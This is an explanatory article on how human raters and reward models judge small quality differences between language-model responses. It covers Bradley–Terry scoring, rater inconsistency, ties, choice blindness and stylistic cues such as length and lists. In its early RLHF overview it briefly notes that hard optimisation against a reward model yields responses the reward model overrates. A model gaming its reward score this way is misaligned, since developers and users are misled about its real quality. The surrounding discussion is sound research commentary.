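# How human raters and reward models distinguish small differences in quality between language model responses

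## What is a small difference in quality between two responses?

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Training on a large amount of writing makes it fluent but doesn't make it a good assistant, and for most requests nobody can write a formula that separates good answers from bad ones. Developers therefore show a person two responses to the same request and record which one the person thinks is better. They use many thousands of these comparisons to train the model further or to rank it against other models. The person making the comparison is called a *rater*, and may be a paid annotator, an expert or an ordinary user.

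*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert's textbook on the method, gives the usual reason for having people compare answers instead of writing them: they find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But the answers in many pairs don't differ that clearly. Lambert shows how noisy such data can be with a screenshot of ChatGPT offering him two answers with almost the same content.

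### From a choice to a training signal

The procedure goes back to work on simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people watch pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and pick the one with the better behaviour. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the idea to OpenAI's GPT-3 and to the wide mix of requests that its users typed in. After some initial training on answers that people had written, they went through these steps:

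1. The language model writes several responses to one *prompt*, the text that a user sends.
2. A rater puts the responses in order. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and showed them between four and nine responses at a time; a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Two responses to one prompt, with a record of which the rater judged better, make a *preference pair*.
3. The developers train a second model on these pairs. This *reward model* learns to judge responses as people would, usually by giving each a number, and training pushes the number for the preferred response above the number for the other. The first number minus the second is the *reward difference*.
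4. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The language model in this role is the *policy*.

Ouyang and colleagues also added a penalty for drifting from the policy's starting point, since optimising hard against the score can produce responses that the reward model overrates. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes a shorter method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, without a separate reward model.

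Much of the rater's judgment is lost between the second step and the third. Lambert reports that in early work at Anthropic, raters placed each comparison on an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, and the researchers then reduced the answer to a binary label. Training therefore treated slight and strong preferences the same, although some training losses do use the strength of the preference. The response labelled "chosen" only has to be better than the other, and both may be wrong.

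Collecting human choices is slow and expensive, so many teams now have models do the judging. An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to compare or grade responses. A *generative reward model* is a language model trained to write out an assessment before giving its verdict. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which accompanies a dataset of human comparisons from NVIDIA, contrasts this design with the conventional one, in which a single added layer converts the network's internal state at the end of the response into a score. Both human and machine judges may use a *rubric*, a written list of criteria for checking a response.

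### Close in wording, close in quality

Suppose a user asks where the green-and-yellow wire goes in a British plug. One response is "Connect it to the earth pin," and the other is "Connect it to the live pin." The responses differ by only one word, but following the second could kill someone.

Suppose a user asks for a polite way to turn down a dinner invitation. One response is "Thank you, but I have a very early start tomorrow." The other is "I'd have loved to, but I already have plans that evening." The two share little wording, but neither seems better than the other.

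A third user asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. One response is "Six minutes, then straight into cold water." The other is "Six minutes in boiling water, then into cold water so that the yolk stops setting." Both are right, but the second is probably a little better because it gives the reason for the cold water, which may keep a beginner from skipping that step.

The *quality gap* is how much better one response is than the other by the intended standard of comparison. It is huge for the wire, close to zero for the invitation and small for the egg. A *close pair* is a preference pair with a small quality gap, however much the wording differs, so the egg and the invitation are both close pairs. A *minimal pair* consists of two responses that differ in only a few words or one feature, like the two about the wire. Developers sometimes build minimal pairs on purpose. *Lecture 8* of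 the course that accompanies Lambert's book gives the prompt "Describe the ocean" with an instruction to answer in lower case. The two responses open with nearly the same words, but one breaks the instruction by using capital letters, which a few lines of code can detect without a rater.

People who call two responses "near-identical" may mean any of these things. A program that counts shared words would call the wire pair near-identical but not the invitations, while a rater who cares about usefulness would do the opposite. The distinction matters because the cases need different treatment. For the wire pair, one careful rater is enough, and the label is useful. More care won't help with the invitations, because neither is better. A single verdict on the egg pair is weak evidence, but a hundred verdicts would probably lean one way.

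The size of the quality gap also depends on the standard used to judge the responses. Two responses might state the same facts, one in a plain paragraph and the other in a list with bold headings. They would differ only in *style*, which means length, formatting and tone rather than content. The quality gap is zero if the instructions ask raters to judge only accuracy, but there may be a gap if they ask which response a hurried reader could use more easily.

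### How choices become distances

Psychologists met the same problem a century ago with schoolwork. No ruler measures the excellence of handwriting, but judges can say which of two specimens is better. In 1927 Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the observation that one observer, shown the same pair on different occasions, does not always give the same answer. He concluded that the impression a specimen makes is not fixed. It fluctuates around a typical value, and he defined his scale so that the fluctuations follow the bell-shaped normal curve. When two specimens lie far apart on the scale, their fluctuations rarely reverse the order. When they lie close together, reversals are common, and their frequency shows how close. His law turns the frequency into a distance:

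$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Here $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the positions of the two specimens, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the spreads of the impressions they make, and $\rho$ is the correlation between those impressions. The term $x_{12}$ is the point on the normal curve that matches the share of judgments in favour of specimen 1. An even split gives 0, a 55 per cent share gives about 0.13, and an 84 per cent share gives about 1.

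Reward models mostly rest on a close relative of this law. Under the *Bradley–Terry model*, the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B is the logistic function of A's score minus B's score:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the Bradley–Terry model in 1928 for rating chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*). It replaces Thurstone's normal curve with the logistic curve, which has a very similar shape. In his review *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) found that the two give nearly the same results in applications.

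Hamilton and colleagues trace one argument for the formula to the statistician I. J. Good. It assumes only that odds multiply, so that if raters favour A over B by 2 to 1, and B over C by 3 to 1, they favour A over C by 6 to 1. The logarithms of the odds then add, which gives the Bradley–Terry model, in which each response has its own score and the logarithm of the odds for any pair is the difference between their scores.

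The table gives examples of what a small difference in score amounts to. The last column assumes that two raters choose independently, each with the probability in the previous column.

| Reward difference | Odds for the higher-scoring response | Probability that a rater picks it | Probability that two raters agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 to 1 | 0.55 | 0.505 |
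| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

Near zero the curve is almost straight, and each 0.1 of reward difference adds about two and a half percentage points to the probability that a rater prefers the better response. At a difference of 0.2, the better response still loses 45 times in 100, and two raters agree barely more than half the time. Raters therefore often contradict each other when the difference is small, and the same rater may contradict an earlier choice. An experimenter would need about 400 independent choices on a single pair to distinguish a 55 per cent preference from an even split, if the gap from 50 per cent has to be twice its standard error. About 20 would be enough for a 73 per cent preference.

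Only the difference between reward scores for the same prompt has meaning. Scores of 7.2 and 7.0 predict the same choices as scores of −3.0 and −3.2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, notes that adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt doesn't change any predicted preference. A poem with a score of 3 is therefore not necessarily better than a proof with a score of 1. The difference in reward is also the reward model's estimate, which may be far from the actual difference in quality.

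### Other reasons for a divided vote

A rater who sees no difference may have no way to record that. Thurstone allowed no "equal" judgments, and Bradley's basic method excludes them too. Some later interfaces, such as the public comparison site Arena, which Lambert cites, offer a *tie*, a verdict that neither response is better. Christiano and colleagues let raters mark two clips as equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or as impossible to compare, in which case they discarded the pair. When raters who see no difference have to choose anyway, an arbitrary choice is recorded as a full preference, and only repeated judgments of the same pair would show that it was arbitrary.

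Raters also make careless mistakes, even when one option is much better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10 per cent of the time. Under that assumption, the better option can be expected to win at most 95 per cent of the votes, however large the reward difference. A rater who skims the wire pair may make this kind of mistake by missing the one word that matters.

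Some responses are harder to judge than others. Thurstone's companion paper, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, describes imaginary specimens B and C of equal average excellence, both better than A, with C much harder to evaluate. Judges might choose B over A 90 or 95 per cent of the time but C over A only 70 or 80 per cent, even though the difference in quality is the same. The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for difficulty, so the comparison of C with A, taken alone, would yield a smaller difference in score than the comparison of B with A.

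Raters can also want different things. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, stresses that preference labels are judgments people make under instructions, time pressure and cultural habit, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree. Thurstone recognized that his own law extends from one observer to a group only if the group is not split by prejudices for or against particular elements of a specimen.

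Bradley's review includes a small example from his 1952 paper with Terry, in which two judges tasted roast pork from pigs on three diets and compared each pair of diets five times. The first judge chose diet 1 in only one of its ten comparisons, while the second liked it best and chose it in seven. Bradley's fitted values imply that the first judge would pick diet 1 over diet 3 about 10 per cent of the time and the second about 76 per cent. Pooling their votes gives 43 per cent, a score difference of less than 0.3. Anybody who saw only the pooled votes would mistake the two diets for a close pair, and more votes from the same two judges would make the estimate more precise without correcting that mistake.

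A single score per response can hide even more than that. For example, one rater might rank three responses A > B > C, another B > C > A, and a third C > A > B. Two of the three raters then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* gives this limit as a reason to look beyond scalar rewards. The Bradley–Terry model fits these preferences best by giving all three responses the same score, although no rater considers any two of them equal.

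## How consistently do people choose between two close responses?

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether people repeat their choices. The paper's 87 participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair drew on stored facts about the participant and the other did not. Participants could call either answer "much better" or "slightly better", or call the two "about the same". Three days later, ten of them repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again in 34 of the 46 cases (74 per cent) where they had first called it much better, and in 17 of the 29 (59 per cent) where they had called it slightly better.

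The Bradley–Terry model predicts that people choose more consistently when their preference is strong than when it is slight, but the sample is too small to establish a difference. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 41 to 74 per cent for slight preferences and about 60 to 84 per cent for strong ones. The two rates differ by 15 percentage points, with an interval of roughly −6 to +36. These intervals are too narrow because they treat the 75 repeats as independent, although they came from only ten people.

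A participant who answered at random, but chose "about the same" as often as people did in the main dataset (18 per cent of judgments), would repeat a choice about 41 per cent of the time. This is below 50 per cent because switching to "about the same" on the second occasion counted as changing sides. The slight preferences therefore probably carried some information, but they may have carried almost none. The researchers considered them too unreliable and used only the 291 clear preferences, out of 673, for their reward model.

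The two responses in each pair also differed considerably in wording. For each participant, the researchers had a language model select from 100 candidate pairs the 15 with the largest differences that came from the stored facts. The result therefore describes people who slightly prefer one of two quite different answers, and it may not apply to minimal pairs.

Larger repeat tests of this kind seem to be rare. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that in the most widely used preference datasets the same person rarely judges the same output twice. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, did repeat some pairs, but they asked how similar two responses were, not which was better. Eight people rated pairs on a five-point scale, and each saw three pairs again at least a dozen items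 later with the sides swapped. They gave the same rating for similarity of meaning in 19 of 24 repeats, and their ratings never differed by more than one point, though some people may have remembered their earlier answers.

Different people agreed with each other much less. Qiu and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They found 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form, such as layout and sentence construction. Each person seems to have had a fairly steady idea of when two responses mean the same thing, but those ideas differed between people. Raters may therefore disagree about whether two responses are close even before they judge which is better.

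### Two people, one pair

Suppose that every rater prefers response A with the same probability $p$. Two raters both pick A with probability $p^2$ and both pick B with probability $(1-p)^2$, so they agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

The agreement figures in the earlier table, such as 0.61 when $p$ is 0.73, come from this formula. It also gives the chance that one rater makes the same choice twice, if that rater does not remember the first occasion.

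Suppose instead that 73 per cent of people always choose A and the other 27 per cent always choose B. Two people picked at random still agree 61 per cent of the time, but each would repeat their own choice every time. Agreement between raters therefore doesn't show whether individuals are unsure or whether they fall into two groups with firm and opposite views. Asking the same people again can show this, which is why the shortage of repeat tests matters.

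An average agreement rate also doesn't show how disagreement is spread across pairs. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites a rate of about 63 per cent between researchers and annotators for HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations that Anthropic published in 2022. Agreement would be 62.5 per cent if raters split 75 to 25 on every pair, but also if they chose at random on three quarters of the pairs and all agreed on the rest. Labels would be informative for every pair in the first case but for only a quarter of pairs in the second. An experimenter would need several judgments of each pair to tell which case is closer to the truth.

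Later studies give a wide range of figures. *TaP* (2025) reports that human annotators agreed nearly 80 per cent of the time on 300 pairs, each with responses from two different models, and compares this with a range of 60 to 75 per cent. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses one at a time, and the average correlation between their ratings was 0.967. This is compatible with the lower figures for pairs. If a set contains both very good and very bad responses, the large differences dominate the correlation, so it can be high even when raters disagree about the order of many responses that are close in quality.

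### What a tie can mean

Measured agreement also depends on how a study counts ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas and could declare a tie. Two people gave the same verdict in 44 per cent of comparisons and opposite verdicts in 10 per cent. In the remaining 46 per cent, one declared a tie and the other preferred one of the ideas. The 44 per cent figure alone therefore exaggerates how much their tastes conflicted, because most disagreements were about whether there was a difference worth reporting.

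Raters may disagree because they have different thresholds for how much better a response must be before they prefer it. In the example of the two answers about boiling an egg, one answer adds the reason for the cold water. Two raters may both notice the addition and think it helps a little, but one calls that answer better and the other calls the pair a tie.

A tie can also mean that the rater couldn't decide, which is different from deciding that the responses are equal. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how raters read the two responses. Those who went back and forth between them at least twice disagreed with other raters more often, which the study interprets as indecision. Re-reading, by contrast, was more common among raters who agreed. Some undecided raters will choose a tie if the interface allows it, and others will pick one of the responses.

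Ties may also reflect the prompt more than the models' relative quality. On sites where users compare answers from two anonymous models, the usual rating systems treat a tie as evidence that the models are equally good and move their ratings closer together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested this assumption on three public datasets in which 30 to 40 per cent of comparisons were ties. When they stopped updating the ratings after ties, the ratings predicted later outcomes, including ties, 0.5 to 3 per cent better in relative terms, depending on the rating system. Dropping the same number of updates at random made no real difference, so the gain didn't come from using less data.

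Tang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Ties were 37 per cent more likely on prompts graded 0 for difficulty and 35 per cent more likely on prompts graded 0 for subjectivity. The gap between the two models' ratings had little effect on ties, which became slightly rarer only in the tenth of comparisons where the gap was largest.

This makes sense if both models can answer an easy question. A strong model and a weak one will both give the capital of France, and a user who calls that a tie is right about the responses, even though the models aren't equally able. Two models with the same overall rating can also give one good answer and one bad answer to a particular prompt. So the experiment gives reason to doubt ties as evidence about models, but it doesn't show how often users declare a tie when two responses differ in quality.

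### Reasons for choices that people had not made

Wu used a method from psychology to test whether raters recognise their own choices. In the original experiments, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, secretly swapped the chosen face for the other, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, a failure psychologists call *choice blindness*. When they missed a swap, they explained, often in detail, why they had preferred a face they had turned down.

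Wu recruited 50 people through the crowdwork site Prolific, and each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. Half of the comparisons were each followed by a new page that showed one response by itself, and the participant had to justify choosing it. For each person, four of these pages showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that described it as their selection. The pages had no A or B labels, and participants couldn't see the two responses side by side again.

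Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 per cent, with a confidence interval from about 6 to 14 per cent. Of the 50 participants, 39 objected to none of their four swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star, and was then shown the rejected response in its place. The participant praised the rejected response as "specific and accurate", although it wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet.

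Wu had language models sort the written reasons and then checked the results by hand:

- In 71 trials, the reason was too vague to match either response, such as a remark that the response was good.
- In 69 trials, the reason fitted the response that the participant had originally chosen and not the one on the page.
- In 42 trials, the reason fitted the swapped response, for example by praising a list of steps that the original choice didn't contain.
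- In the other 18, the participant pointed out the swap.

It is easy to read too much into the figure of 91 per cent undetected. Only the 42 trials in the third group clearly show people defending a response they had rejected. The 69 in the second group could equally come from participants who remembered a good reason and typed it without reading the page closely. Nine participants noticed the swap but never objected, and described it only in the questionnaire afterwards. The experiment changed what people saw only after they had chosen, so their original choices may all have been sound, and the result gives no error rate for ordinary labels.

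A fluent explanation is weak evidence that a rater holds the recorded preference. When participants did not notice that their choice had been swapped, the reasons they gave were about as long as their genuine ones and took about as long to write. This weakens a common safeguard, which is to ask raters for written reasons to check that they chose with care.

The experiment can't show whether swaps are harder to notice when responses are similar. Wu excluded pairs with nearly identical texts, which removed many minimal pairs, and doesn't report how people's detection rate varied with similarity or strength of preference. He reports that LLM judges accepted a false account of their choice more readily when their preference was weak. But he classed a preference as weak if it disagreed with the dataset's human label, which is a poor measure of preference strength.

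### Preferences made on the spot

Some people who can't recognise their choice may have had no settled preference to begin with. Ghafouri and colleagues make this argument from research on opinion surveys. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. They seemed to have no opinion on the matter but answered anyway. Such an answer is called a *non-attitude*. A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind.

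The two polite refusals from the previous section could easily produce non-attitudes, because neither is better but a rater still has to choose one. The egg answers could produce constructed preferences. A rater who is thinking about brevity will pick the short one, but the same rater will pick the longer one if they have just burned their breakfast. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that constructed preferences can be useful. Someone who chooses A in 75 per cent of settings has a weak preference for A, and it can be reasonable to train on it. Asking repeatedly cannot recover a preference from a non-attitude, because the rater has none.

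Ghafouri and colleagues looked at PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models, and found 44 cases in which one person had rated the same exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a scale of 0 to 100. One participant scored a friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Because these cases involve ratings, they are only indirect evidence of how consistently people choose between two responses.

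These counts don't measure how common either is, because the researchers picked the 44 cases for their inconsistency. The classification also depends partly on content. The researchers think a greeting gives no basis for a preference, so an unstable score for a greeting is a non-attitude more or less by definition.

In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. When the same person rated two prompts that meant the same thing in different words, the two ratings were more than 30 points apart in 17 per cent of cases. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half.

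Removing inconsistency made the verdicts stricter, whereas removing random noise should have left the average roughly unchanged. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency shifts ratings in one direction, and that adding more raters of the same sort won't cancel it out. At least part of the effect may have another explanation, because somebody who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering would then select strict raters as well as careful ones. The researchers leave open whether filtering leads to a better reward model. They expect people to have stable preferences when one response is clearly better than the other.

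### Items, raters or format

When two raters disagree, the pair may be ambiguous, the raters may want different things, or the way they were asked may have caused the disagreement. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tried to separate these causes. They gave 720 pairs from Anthropic's data to 33 computer science graduate students, with two students per pair. Each student judged the same material in two formats at different times. In one they scored each response from 1 to 5 by itself, and in the other they chose between the two responses or declared no preference.

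In the comparison format, two students gave the same verdict on 59 per cent of pairs and opposite verdicts on 19 per cent. Dsouza and Kovatchev also worked out which response each student had scored higher in the scoring format. By that measure, two students agreed on 54 per cent of pairs and gave opposite verdicts on 14 per cent. The researchers therefore found no sign that comparing is more reliable than scoring, although developers often prefer comparisons because they consider them more reliable.

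Each student's comparisons matched that student's own scores on 60 per cent of pairs and contradicted them on 12 per cent. The 60 per cent is barely higher than the agreement between different students using the same format, but switching formats reversed the preferred response less often than switching students did.

Dsouza and Kovatchev then looked for pairs that were ambiguous in every format. For each format, they took the items on which two students' scores differed most. The overlap between the two sets was 0.25, where 1 would mean the sets were identical. They conclude that very few items are ambiguous in themselves, and that difficulty depends more on the design of the task.

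That conclusion is probably too strong. With only two raters per item, whether they disagree depends largely on chance. If a pair is close, with $p$ at 0.55, two raters will agree about half the time, so the same pair can look clear in one format and ambiguous in the other. A stable set of close pairs could therefore produce a low overlap. Ten raters per pair in each format would be a much better test.

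Differences in what raters want are harder to find with repeat tests. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each could be consistent and still disagree with the other two. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined, so some of the disagreement they found may come from different ideas of what it means. According to Wu's summary, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found diverging preferences in more than 30 per cent of examples and traced them to systematic causes, which also suggests that the disagreement is not purely noise.

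### What makes verdicts more consistent

More raters help if they lean the same way, but close pairs need a great many. The earlier estimate of about 400 judgments gives an experimenter only an even chance of detecting a 55 per cent preference. To have an 80 per cent chance, with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the number of independent judgments has to be about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2.$$

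That comes to roughly 780 judgments of a single pair when $p$ is 0.55 and about 35 when $p$ is 0.73. A developer who wants the majority to pick the right response, but doesn't need proof that it did, needs fewer judgments. The table shows the chance that the majority is right for an odd number of raters who choose independently.

| Raters | Majority is right, $p$ = 0.55 | Majority is right, $p$ = 0.73 |
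| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| 101 | 0.84 | over 0.99 |

Using five raters instead of one is well worthwhile for the clearer pair but nearly useless for the close one. A developer with a fixed budget would do better to collect the extra judgments on clearer pairs, unless the close pairs matter for a particular reason.

Pooling judgments across pairs requires fewer judgments of each pair than pooling within one, and the general tendency it measures can be very stable even when the verdict on any one pair is not. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on where to place advertisements in a model's response, repeatedly split its human judgments into random halves and estimated people's preferences among placements from each half. The reliability across halves was 0.966 when the advertisement had no label and 0.975 when it had one.

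Clearer instructions probably help too, though the evidence is indirect. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three people compared pairs using a protocol with four defined axes and two separate labels for ties. All three gave the same label to 70 of 100 items, and their agreement beyond chance was 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect (Fleiss' kappa). Dsouza and Kovatchev's students, who were given no definition of quality, reached 0.40 on a related measure. But the tasks, people and labels also differed, so the instructions may account for only some of the gap. A direct test would give the same pairs to two groups of similar raters and change only the instructions.

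MultiPref, one of the datasets in *Diverging Preferences*, records whether raters have a degree in order to judge their expertise, but this doesn't establish that experts agree more on close pairs. Inconsistent raters are also hard to screen out in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits explained little or none of the inconsistency in PluriHarms, and that it persisted among people who passed attention checks. To find out which raters are consistent on close pairs, a developer will probably have to show them some of the pairs twice.

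## What makes people prefer one of two similar responses?

Individual judgments between similar responses are unreliable, but raters may still share a preference for longer answers, bullet points or a confident tone. Detecting such a preference requires comparing responses to the same prompt. Otherwise, long answers could score higher just because the people who ask for them give generous scores.

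*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) made this comparison with PRISM, the dataset in which Ghafouri and colleagues found people contradicting their own scores. In late 2023, PRISM's participants first used sliders to show how important various qualities of AI responses were to them, such as being factual, safe or creative. They then held about six conversations each. Up to four models answered the opening message of every conversation, and the participant scored each answer from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 of these answers, from 21 models and scored by 1,396 participants.

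The researchers computed twelve features from the text of each answer. Seven were stand-ins for qualities in the survey. For example, similarity in meaning between answer and prompt stood in for helpfulness. The survey had never asked about the other five: length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, phrases of praise or validation, and refusals or disclaimers. The model for an answer's score $s$ was

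$$s = \alpha_{\text{conversation}} + \sum_k \beta_k x_k + \mu_{\text{model}} + \pi_{\text{position}} + \varepsilon.$$

The term $\alpha$ absorbs everything that the answers in one conversation share, including the question and the participant's generosity. The terms $\mu$ and $\pi$ absorb the average appeal of each model and the answer's place on the screen. Each weight $\beta_k$ then gives the change in score that goes with one standard deviation more of feature $x_k$, among answers to the same prompt. These are some of the weights:

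| Feature | Change in score per standard deviation |
| --- | --- |
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Refusals or disclaimers | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence (no cut-off or repetitive text) | +1.58 |
| Phrases of caution | +0.05 |

Length, which the survey left out, had the strongest association with scores. The model's identity and the answer's position alone explained 19.5% of the variation in scores within conversations. Adding the seven stand-ins raised this to 22.6%, adding the five unsurveyed features instead raised it to 23.1%, and adding both sets raised it to 25.6%. The two sets carry mostly different information, since their separate gains total 6.7 percentage points, only slightly more than the joint gain of 6.1. About three quarters of the variation remains unexplained, partly because of the inconsistency described in the previous section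 and probably also because none of the twelve features measures whether an answer is correct.

Participants did not rate most of these answers as close in quality. In a typical conversation, the best and worst scores were 52 points apart. Later in each conversation, participants compared two answers from the same model, which should usually be closer in quality. The weight on length in these later comparisons was 1.84. The weights from the opening round predicted the preferred answer in 54.8 per cent of 17,908 such pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Average preferences for style and relevance are therefore weak predictors of which answer a participant will choose in a particular comparison of this kind.

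The same weight on length may not apply to current models, which write much longer answers than the older models in PRISM. The median answer in PRISM was only 57 words long, and PRISM capped the length. One more sentence in such a short answer often supplies something the user needed.

### Judging a quality from its signs

Readers can't observe helpfulness directly, so they infer it from a response's length, layout and tone. Chen and colleagues describe this inference with the *lens model*, an account of judgment from 1950s psychology. In this model, a judge gives each visible cue some weight, and errs when that weight is more or less than the cue's actual relation to the hidden quality justifies.

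Length is a good cue for choosing between the two answers about boiling an egg, because the extra words are useful. If the extra words had praised the user for asking, a reader who chose the longer answer would have picked the worse one.

After each conversation, PRISM participants also rated their favourite answer on the seven qualities, so Chen and colleagues could check which cues went with which impressions. Participants rated longer answers as more "factual and informative" and answers with lists and headings as more helpful. Similarity to the prompt, the stand-in for helpfulness, had almost no relation to perceived helpfulness. All these associations were weak, at most about 0.1 of a standard deviation. Because "factual and informative" combines two qualities, participants who gave long answers high marks may have meant only that the answers were informative, and they may well have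 been right.

When Chen and colleagues used text features as stand-ins for qualities, they found almost no sign that people who care more about a quality reward it more. Participants who rated a quality one standard deviation more important put only 0.09 points more weight on the matching text feature, on average across the seven features (95 per cent confidence interval −0.08 to 0.25).

When the researchers instead measured each quality by how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the answer, the figure rose to 0.85. When they deliberately matched each priority with the wrong quality, the effect averaged about zero. So people who say they value creativity do tend to score models higher if others find those models creative, but we can learn little from their priorities about the word counts and layouts they reward.

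Concrete requests were more informative. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. The weight on length seems to vary a good deal between participants, with an average of 0.23 and an estimated standard deviation of 0.17. If the weights are normally distributed, roughly one participant in eleven prefers shorter answers, other things equal. But six conversations are too few to identify these people reliably. A model with no personal information ordered 65.8 per cent of pairs correctly, and the most useful personal information added only 0.13 percentage points.

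The reasons participants gave for particular choices matched their impressions of the answer far more closely than they matched its measured features. A rater who writes "it was more helpful" may be describing a real impression without knowing that a bulleted list helped to create it. Developers will therefore have to measure layout to learn whether it influenced their raters.

### What raters look at before they choose

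Raters can only use the cues they notice. *Tracing How Annotators Think*, the source of the earlier finding on indecision, recorded what 300 people read before choosing between responses from the helpfulness portion of HH-RLHF. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs. The text stayed blurred until the participant moved the mouse over it, so the researchers knew which words each person uncovered, in what order and for how long.

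Many participants stopped reading before the end. They skipped an average of about 22 words in the response they rejected and 16 in the one they chose, mostly in the later part. They went back to the response they eventually chose in 38 per cent of trials and to the one they rejected in 25 per cent. Among those who re-read anything, 74 per cent returned to their chosen response last, which the researchers interpret as a final check.

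This suggests that people often lean toward one response partway through reading and then look for confirmation. A longer response could also impress raters who never read its ending, because they can see its length even when the text is blurred. The experiment didn't test this directly.

Participants re-read no more often when the two responses were similar in meaning, which is slightly surprising because similar responses might be expected to prompt a second look. However, the result doesn't show how people read responses that are close in quality, since responses with similar meanings can differ greatly in quality, like the two about the wire.

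The researchers related reading behaviour to agreement between raters, but did not report whether reading behaviour improves predictions of which response a person will choose. The differences they found were small, with people who disagreed taking 338 milliseconds per word and people who agreed taking 315. A last look at the chosen response is also a poor predictor in principle, because it may happen after the decision. Long attention to a phrase is hard to interpret too. One participant, comparing answers about flavourings for beef patties, lingered on a claim that mayonnaise is used as a weapon, and then chose the response that contained it.

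### Letting a program find the features

Chen and colleagues could only measure features they had thought of. A rater may care about something that isn't on anyone's list. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) addressed this by prompting language models to propose principles that explain the choices in a dataset. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, searched for features in the data in these steps:

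1. They converted each response into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one response's embedding from the other's.
2. They trained a *sparse autoencoder* on the results. This small network describes each difference using a few features, here about four per pair out of a possible 32.
3. They gave a language model five pairs in which a feature was strong and asked it to describe the feature. They kept the descriptions that held up on other pairs.
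4. They estimated how each feature changes a response's chance of winning, with the difference in length held constant.

The table shows some of the features they found in five datasets. Community Alignment is a recent collection of comparisons between deliberately varied answers from one model. The Reddit data consists of Reddit users' posts and votes.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
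| --- | --- | --- |
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Practical steps instead of advice on mindset | +17 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |

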